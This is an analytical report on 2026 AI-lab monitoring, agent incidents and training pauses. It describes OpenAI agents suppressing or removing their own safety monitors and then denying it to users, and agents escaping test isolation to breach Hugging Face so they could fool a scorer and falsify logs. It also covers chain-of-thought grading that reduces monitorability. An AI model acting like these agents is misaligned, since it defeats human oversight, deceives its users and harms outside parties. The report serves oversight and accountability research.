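| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
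| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads both prompts and outputs also checks everything the simpler monitor flags. In total, it processed roughly half of the text from common agent software. The lower sampling rates give much less protection. If each exchange has a 0.2% chance of being selected, the monitor has only an 18% chance of checking any part of a 100-exchange task, and the exchange it checks may be harmless.

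A company can check an AI agent's action before it happens or afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a check that runs before the action, which the company built in August for its test environments. A classifier looks for attempts to break out of the environment or to use an unexpected internet connection. If it finds one, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents happens afterwards, which engineers call offline monitoring.

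Checking an agent's action before it runs can prevent harm, but the check has to be fast, and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. A later check can be slower and consider many actions together, but it may come too late. OpenAI offers a similar service for agents that customers build on its models, and its guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern and that stopping the agent does not undo the action.

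OpenAI combined the two approaches for its long-running model. The new monitor follows the whole trajectory while the agent works, so it can detect a series of steps that look acceptable individually but together break a rule. It can then pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. One weakness of the design is that the user is waiting for the work and so has a reason to treat the alert as a false alarm.

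### How 90% coverage can stop 36% of dangerous actions

Coverage, recall and the false-positive rate don't measure whether anyone acts on a monitor's alerts in time. In the earlier example, a monitor with 90% coverage and 80% recall flagged 72 of 100 dangerous actions. If staff review only half of those alerts before the harm is done, they stop 36. The company could truthfully advertise both percentages even though 64 of the 100 dangerous actions went ahead.

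The company should speed up its reviews. Reviewing every alert in time would double the number of actions stopped, from 36 to 72, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to 45 and perfect coverage only to 40.

An outsider most needs the coverage figure, though, because it is the hardest of the three to check. An assessor with access to the system could plant realistic test attacks, count how many the monitor flags, and time the staff's response. But this tests the monitor only where the assessor thinks to plant an attack. To measure coverage, the assessor needs a complete list of what the company's agents are doing, including work that never reaches the monitor and so is missing from its records.

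The figure of 36 assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly across all activity. If half of them fell in the tenth that the monitor does not check, the company would stop only 20.

Coverage matters even more when an agent needs many steps to do serious harm. Suppose a plan takes five dangerous actions, the monitor covers 90% of agents, and each action by a covered agent has a 40% chance of being stopped. If the chances are independent, the company interrupts 92% of the plans by covered agents but none of the plans by the others, or 83% overall. With longer plans, the total gets closer to 90% but never exceeds it.

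Anthropic makes a similar argument about repeated chances in its August risk report. As thezvi summarises it, a model could not cause a catastrophe without thinking about it so often that a monitor would catch it at least once. The arithmetic supports this for agents that the monitors cover. Thezvi doubts the argument because the warning signs might look much like the milder misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate.

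### What Anthropic's monitors missed

Anthropic's August report describes an incident that the company's monitors could not have caught. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff noticed the agents only because of the damage.

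Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company says its current controls would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the permission checks. However, when it published the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

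Tests of new models were another gap in monitoring. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations run in an outside company's environment. Anthropic found the incidents only after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to investigate. It wrote that its work on monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

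Even within the monitored traffic, a dangerous action could fail to reach a human reviewer. Anthropic's staff review about 50 trajectories a week by hand. To make that possible, a second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. If a monitor flags 80% of attacks and the next stage discards half of those, only 40% of all attacks reach a person.

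Anthropic and OpenAI estimate recall with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm that a misaligned agent might do. The main criticism of Anthropic's reporting in GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* is that Anthropic reports how many of these attacks its monitors flag, but not how many survive the later filters. The second-stage figures that thezvi cites partly fill this gap. The human reviewers may also make mistakes. In a related system that checks training tasks for flaws, Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

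Thezvi also criticizes Anthropic for deliberately not monitoring some traffic, such as some kinds of non-coding use, though it logs most of it. He argues that everything an agent does should have at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. This would take few resources, and although a small sample would rarely catch any particular event, it could reveal a category of activity that the company had wrongly assumed to be safe.

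Anthropic did let an outsider, a member of METR's staff, spend three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the system. The tester found several new ones, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and it left the details of the most serious weaknesses out of the public report so that future models would not learn them from their training data. That reason is sensible, but without the details the public cannot judge how much the weaknesses matter.

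### The agents that turned off OpenAI's alerts

In its first five months, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. GovAI points out that if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this is weak evidence of how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches overall.

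On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened their own monitoring. Both agents were doing ordinary work, according to Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. In one case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employees' feedback on Slack, and told it not to post any messages there while it searched. When the monitoring part of the system stalled, the agent first concluded that this rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then changed course and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

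OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new design copied from another project. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it passed a weaker version of this instruction to a helper, and both then treated the weaker version as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had done so, the agent said it had not.

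ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents were too intent on finishing the job, but admits it has no satisfying explanation yet. The company plans to compare how agents behave in paired tests, rerun them many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. One pair of tests might differ only in whether a safety monitor or an ordinary piece of software blocks the agent. If agents removed the monitor more often, over-persistence alone could not explain it. The false denial is harder to explain as over-persistence, because the agent had already told the user that the work was done.

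Neither case received the highest severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts OpenAI's security team. No automatic system stopped either agent, although OpenAI already required an automated reviewer for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. The company has now given the reviewer specific instructions about monitoring.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases. The company was still monitoring the agents themselves, but not what they had launched. OpenAI's earlier figure of 99.9% could have remained accurate, because it measured the share of internal coding traffic that was monitored, not the share of everything the agents launched. Readers can conclude little from a coverage figure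 unless the company also says what it is a share of.

### Why a chain of thought can become less informative

OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors read an agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. An agent that deletes a file might be tidying up or destroying evidence, and its reasoning may show which. This works only if the model does the important part of its reasoning in text, and if the text reflects what drives its behaviour. Neither condition is guaranteed, so companies have to keep measuring how much a monitor can learn from the text, a property that researchers call monitorability.

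Training can make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task. Suppose a model writes "I will fake the test result" in its chain of thought and then does so. If the grader sees this sentence and gives a low score, the model can score higher next time either by not faking the result or by faking it without writing the sentence. If the grader never sees the chain of thought, the model gains nothing by leaving the sentence out.

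OpenAI found in earlier experiments that models can learn to omit incriminating thoughts in this way, and it has a policy against grading the chain of thought directly. In 2026, a new automated check showed that the company had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

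Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale with some models. In its August report, it estimated the share of training episodes in which the chain of thought had reached the reward calculation:

| Model | Share of episodes affected, at least |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

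According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that this substantially reduced the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as shown by the model's results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a monitor can catch a model pursuing a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The company saw no sign that the model's stated reasoning had become less faithful in general. Several times, it believed it had removed almost every source of the problem and then found more.

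In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, partly to rebuild the software that had let the chain of thought reach the graders. Webull reported that new controls are meant to reduce the share of affected episodes to below 0.1%. That percentage is an imperfect target, because a few episodes in which the model is penalized for being open about cheating could do more harm than many in which the grader had no reason to react to the reasoning.

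Monitoring may also affect training without any such accident. If a company changes its training whenever a monitor catches a bad thought, and keeps the changes that stop the alerts, it may gradually select for models whose thoughts don't trigger alerts. Thezvi worries about this. Anthropic considered a related risk when it added a classifier to its training environments, and it modified the environments so that models would have no incentive to evade the classifier.

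When a model becomes harder to monitor, its other safety results become harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra's chain of thought is also harder to monitor. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less, that the monitor misses more, or both. Astra respected security boundaries better in other tests, which supports the first explanation, but the number of flags alone cannot distinguish between the two. To do that, OpenAI would need to report the monitor's recall for each model on the same set of known misbehaviour.

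### What the companies have promised about internal monitoring

OpenAI's plan after the October cases is the firmest promise on internal monitoring. The company intends to require a monitoring safety case, an argument that the monitoring is good enough, for every category of work its agents do, and to automatically terminate any work that falls short. Anthropic's goal of keeping and searching central records of all critical AI development is just as broad, but the company does not treat it as a hard commitment. OpenAI also promises to aim not to grade the chain of thought, and Anthropic says it works hard to avoid training on it, so doing either by accident would not clearly breach these promises.

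Once OpenAI's rule takes effect, a single unmonitored job that kept running would show a breach. An auditor could look for one by comparing a list of everything running on the company's machines with a list of what the monitors had checked. For the chain of thought, the auditor could check the training software's record of what it sent to the graders.

The companies hold all of these records. The public learned of the deleted jobs, the suppressed alerts and the training accidents because the companies chose to disclose them. GovAI knows of no other developers that have published anything about their offline monitoring. GovAI asks companies to report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reaches a human reviewer, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble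 real ones, because the other figures would otherwise mean little. Outsiders would still have to trust the numbers, but an assessor allowed inside the company could check them.

Neither company has set a penalty for breaking these promises. Under OpenAI's plan, the agent's work would end if monitoring failed, but the plan includes no consequence for the company or for the managers who let the work start.

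## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what an outside investigation could establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions, shared their work on an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on the test.

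Many of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among them. Most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. Withholding the model from the public therefore did not protect outsiders from it.

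### Ten weeks from the first message to the alarm

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message asking other agents for a file | Nothing |
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
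| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared software service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests |
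| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the attacker was its own agents, which were by then working their way into its research systems too.

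The monitors that read models' chains of thought did not run on these tests. OpenAI had reported monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that traffic did not include cybersecurity evaluations. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour. An alert might not have been enough to prevent the breach. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and decided they did not need to stop the run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the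 alert is false.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI let three outsiders from AI safety organisations investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

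The outside investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

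The first set of transcripts OpenAI provided was badly incomplete. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts for it by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so it invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set. In the final test, the investigators identified the likely author of 99 of 100 messages. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

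This check worked because the investigators had two records of the same events and could use one to find gaps in the other. With only the transcripts, they could not have known how much was missing. If OpenAI had refused the later visits, they would have based their report on less than a third of the activity.

They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, powered the rest. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

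The investigators also corrected part of the first public account. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, this was the main goal of about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Keeping the answers off the internet would therefore not have removed the more common goal.

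The two August reports seem to conflict about log tampering. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. The investigators could not resolve this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims.

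### What the investigators could not determine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models and what they did between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the message boards of May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail, but not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it or had done enough to prevent another.

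The most important omission is probably the cause in training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's own review found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. An outsider would need the training records to confirm that this was the cause, and METR wants investigators to have them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges an investigation of that scope could take weeks or months.

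The evidence has weak points even on the agreed questions. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

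OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

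One reader of the report's online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted a neutral body to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. The complaint is fair about the scope and the redactions. But OpenAI twice extended the investigation when the outside investigators found gaps in the data, and it would have had little reason to do that if it only wanted the appearance of scrutiny.

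### What OpenAI paused

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by late July, Sam Altman was saying the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's later statements describe four separate measures.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or use tools with internet access | From just after the incident, until OpenAI cleared each type of work |
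| The research model behind most of the attack, and models derived from it | From 25 July, with no restart date given |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued during the pause. OpenAI did not give the start and end dates in its 18 August announcement. It paused both because of the incident and because it was worried about Astra's cyber capabilities, although Altman's remark might suggest that the incident was the only reason.

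Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have confirmed any of this. The press reports relied on the company, and METR's investigators had agreed not to examine its remedies. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. That confirms what OpenAI told the government about a release, but does not establish whether a training run had stopped.

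OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had stopped, but six days later they found another version still in use and shut it down. An outside inspector who relied on the first report would have wrongly confirmed that the shutdown was complete.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and does not require a fixed delay. By that definition, the length of the pause matters less than whether the new safeguards worked when training resumed. Axios noted that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time.

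### How late voluntary reports arrive

The Hugging Face incident was one of many. In October 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents as of 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one June case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

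OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack ten days after the break-in began, whereas the Australian government waited at least two months. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI came forward, so the public would have known about it even if OpenAI had kept quiet, but might not have learned who was responsible.

A late report can mean that the company was slow to discover an incident or slow to disclose it. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its review had so far found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack, though its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other evaluations. The Medicare breach had already happened by then. Either OpenAI had not yet found the breach and needed better detection, or it had found it and waited too long to warn those affected. OpenAI could let outsiders tell which by publishing the date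 it discovered each incident. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure.

The total of 19 is also hard to interpret. It is a minimum, because it includes only cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish. A company that monitors its agents more closely will find more cases, so a developer with none to report may not have looked. The public can learn a great deal from these disclosures about what agents can do, but little about how often they do it or whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than its competitors'.

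### The request for tools to slow AI down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

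The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but they did not specify what the tools should be. Their main concern was automated AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

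They argued that no company could do this alone because of "intense competitive pressure". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they made the same argument about countries. US companies and officials fear that China would take the lead if the US slowed down alone.

OpenAI had just shown that one company can pause some of its training for a few weeks. But its competitors could not verify the pause, so they had little reason to risk pausing too. OpenAI could not have solved this by building its own verification system, because competitors would not let it inspect their training runs and would have no reason to trust its reports about itself. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed arrangements that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once.

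In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. The companies could agree on rules that quickly, but until the verification tools exist, each would have to trust its competitors to follow them.

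## Anthropic's delayed training run of November 2026

OpenAI paused training in the summer and autumn of 2026 after its agents reached systems that were supposed to be closed to them. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run that November, though according to Amodei no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. The company had decided that its next generation of models called for better security and alignment than it had at the time. Anthropic had published no schedule for the run, so outsiders first learned of the planned November start when Amodei announced the delay on 30 November.

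### What Amodei announced

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of their colleagues had made the same move in the preceding months.

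Anthropic also limited the internal deployment of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. In the same essay, Amodei disclosed the pause on general releases.

Anthropic's researchers can still use older models to improve new ones, and Amodei expects that continued smaller-scale research will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

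Amodei calls the measures first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, and describes the 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic could therefore end the wait without breaking a lasting promise.

### What six weeks buys

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its closest competitor by three months, a six-week delay could use up almost half that lead.

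The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later if the pretraining run started six weeks late while the rest of Anthropic's research and development carried on. This need not contradict him, because the next model could be delayed by a different amount than dangerous capabilities.

A simplified example shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days. Suppose Anthropic's research would go 6% faster with the next model than with the one its staff use now. In six weeks, they would do about 44.5 days' worth of research with the new model and 42 without it, so they lose about two and a half days of research to the delay. The loss would be larger if the new model were a bigger improvement. The 6% is invented for illustration, and the group's own model is far more detailed.

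A run that starts in January can also use six more weeks of improvements in training methods, so the model may arrive later but be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. Anthropic can also use the chips reserved for the run for other work during the delay.

A median of two to three days implies that Anthropic would recover about 94% of the six weeks, much more than Amodei's "far from all" suggests. He may have been thinking of the date the next model is finished, which would matter more to customers and competitors.

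Neither figure measures what Amodei gave as the main reason for the delay, time to improve weight security and alignment. If 100 employees spend six weeks on those problems, that is about eleven and a half person-years of work. Anthropic could have reassigned them without delaying the run, but then it would have had new weights to protect before the protection was ready. The next model will be safer from theft from its first day if the work succeeds, however little the delay slows research. But if the work fails and Anthropic starts the run anyway, it will have gained little from the delay beyond a few days.

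### The 14-day wait

Amodei's reason for the wait is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build better ones. He thinks it would be dangerous for a company to let this happen without human intervention and understanding. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic has adopted a shorter one on its own.

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect. Lifland and his colleagues estimated the effect on the automation of AI research and white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

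| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than one wait because the wait applies again to each new model. It is still much shorter than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a rougher calculation. He assumed no progress during each wait and six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, which gives 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days.

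The real effect could be even smaller. Lifland calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental model improvement. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would add far less time than that.

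Other proposals aim for longer delays. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, suggests limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. A LessWrong post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), favours combining a cap with a wait if politics allows, because a cap slows research at once while a wait has more lasting benefits. Lifland also sees some value in Anthropic's short wait as practice for a longer one.

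How much delay Anthropic's 14-day wait causes depends on when the count begins. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and they usually continue with reinforcement learning after pretraining. If the count began at the end of pretraining, the 14 days might pass while Anthropic was still training the model, so nobody would have to wait. If it began with the final checkpoint, staff might use an earlier one that was almost as good for their research in the meantime.

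Nineteen days before Amodei's announcement, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a rule that deals with both problems. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterward, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule would cover the whole model family once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

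The hash would let the auditor establish the starting date without seeing the weights. The auditor would also need records of how staff used the model during the wait, which the hash would not show. A breach of Anthropic's current rule would be just as hard to detect from outside, since one team could break it by asking a new model on day 13 for ideas about training.

### What would confirm the delay

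Anthropic would break its main promise if it began the run too early, but it is hard to say what counts as too early because Amodei gave only the months. If Anthropic had planned to begin on 30 November, the six-week minimum delay would end on 11 January, and a start on 5 January would break the promise. If it had planned to begin on 10 November, the same start would come two weeks after the minimum delay ended.

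It is also unclear which runs the promise covers. Smaller research runs continue, and without a published size limit, outsiders could not tell whether a large experiment was the postponed run under another name.

Anthropic has not published a standard for its January decision. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement what level of weight security or which alignment results would be enough. Starting pretraining in January would not by itself show whether Anthropic had met its standard or lowered it to avoid falling further behind.

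An outsider would need several kinds of evidence to confirm the delay and the measures announced with it.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| A training plan written before the decision | That Anthropic really intended to start in November | Anthropic; its board; an embedded evaluator |
| Records of the jobs on its large clusters | That no run of that size took place before January | Anthropic; an embedded evaluator; in part, any company that supplies the chips |
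| A breakdown of computing power by use | Whether the freed chips went to safety work or to other capabilities research | An independent auditor |
| Staff assignments before and after | That more than 100 people changed their work | Anthropic; the employees themselves |
| The standard for January, with test results | Whether Anthropic met it before starting | Anthropic; an embedded evaluator |
| Dated hashes and records of model use | Whether staff observed the 14-day wait | An auditor |

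The old training plan matters most because it is the only item that could address a LessWrong reader's suspicion that the delay was a natural gap between two runs. Job records could show that the clusters did no pretraining in December, but not that Anthropic had planned any. To make future delays easier to believe, a developer could give its schedule to an outside party before it has any reason to change it.

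Larsen and Dean proposed the breakdown of computing power. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. If Anthropic's share for capabilities research stayed the same throughout the delay, the auditor would know that the company had postponed one run without shifting resources towards safety.

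Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are the outsiders best placed to see most of this evidence, provided their access includes training plans. The announcement sets no penalty for starting the run early, but if the evaluators found that Anthropic had done so, the company would face embarrassment and possibly questions under securities law.

### Critics and defenders

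Some of the suspicion concerns Anthropic's motives. The company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and its shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post relaying a Reuters report, that the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post distrusted the timing because the six weeks would end around when the new US Congress took its seats.

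The rise in the share price suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much. This weakens the argument that Anthropic must have been sincere because it accepted the cost of delaying. The rise does not show that Anthropic delayed the run to please investors.

Critics who take the announcement at face value say it offers too little. Häggström had already compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow from 90 kilometres per hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He faults Amodei for supporting waits of 60 to 90 days only if a law also binds those competitors.

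One LessWrong commenter defended Amodei's position with a calculation. If AI had an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in front and a 60% chance with anyone else in front, stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic. This follows only if the others would carry on exactly as before, and Häggström belongs to a camp that wants companies to stop alone to raise awareness, in the hope of changing what others do. Both percentages are guesses, and a smaller gap between them would make a unilateral stop look much less harmful.

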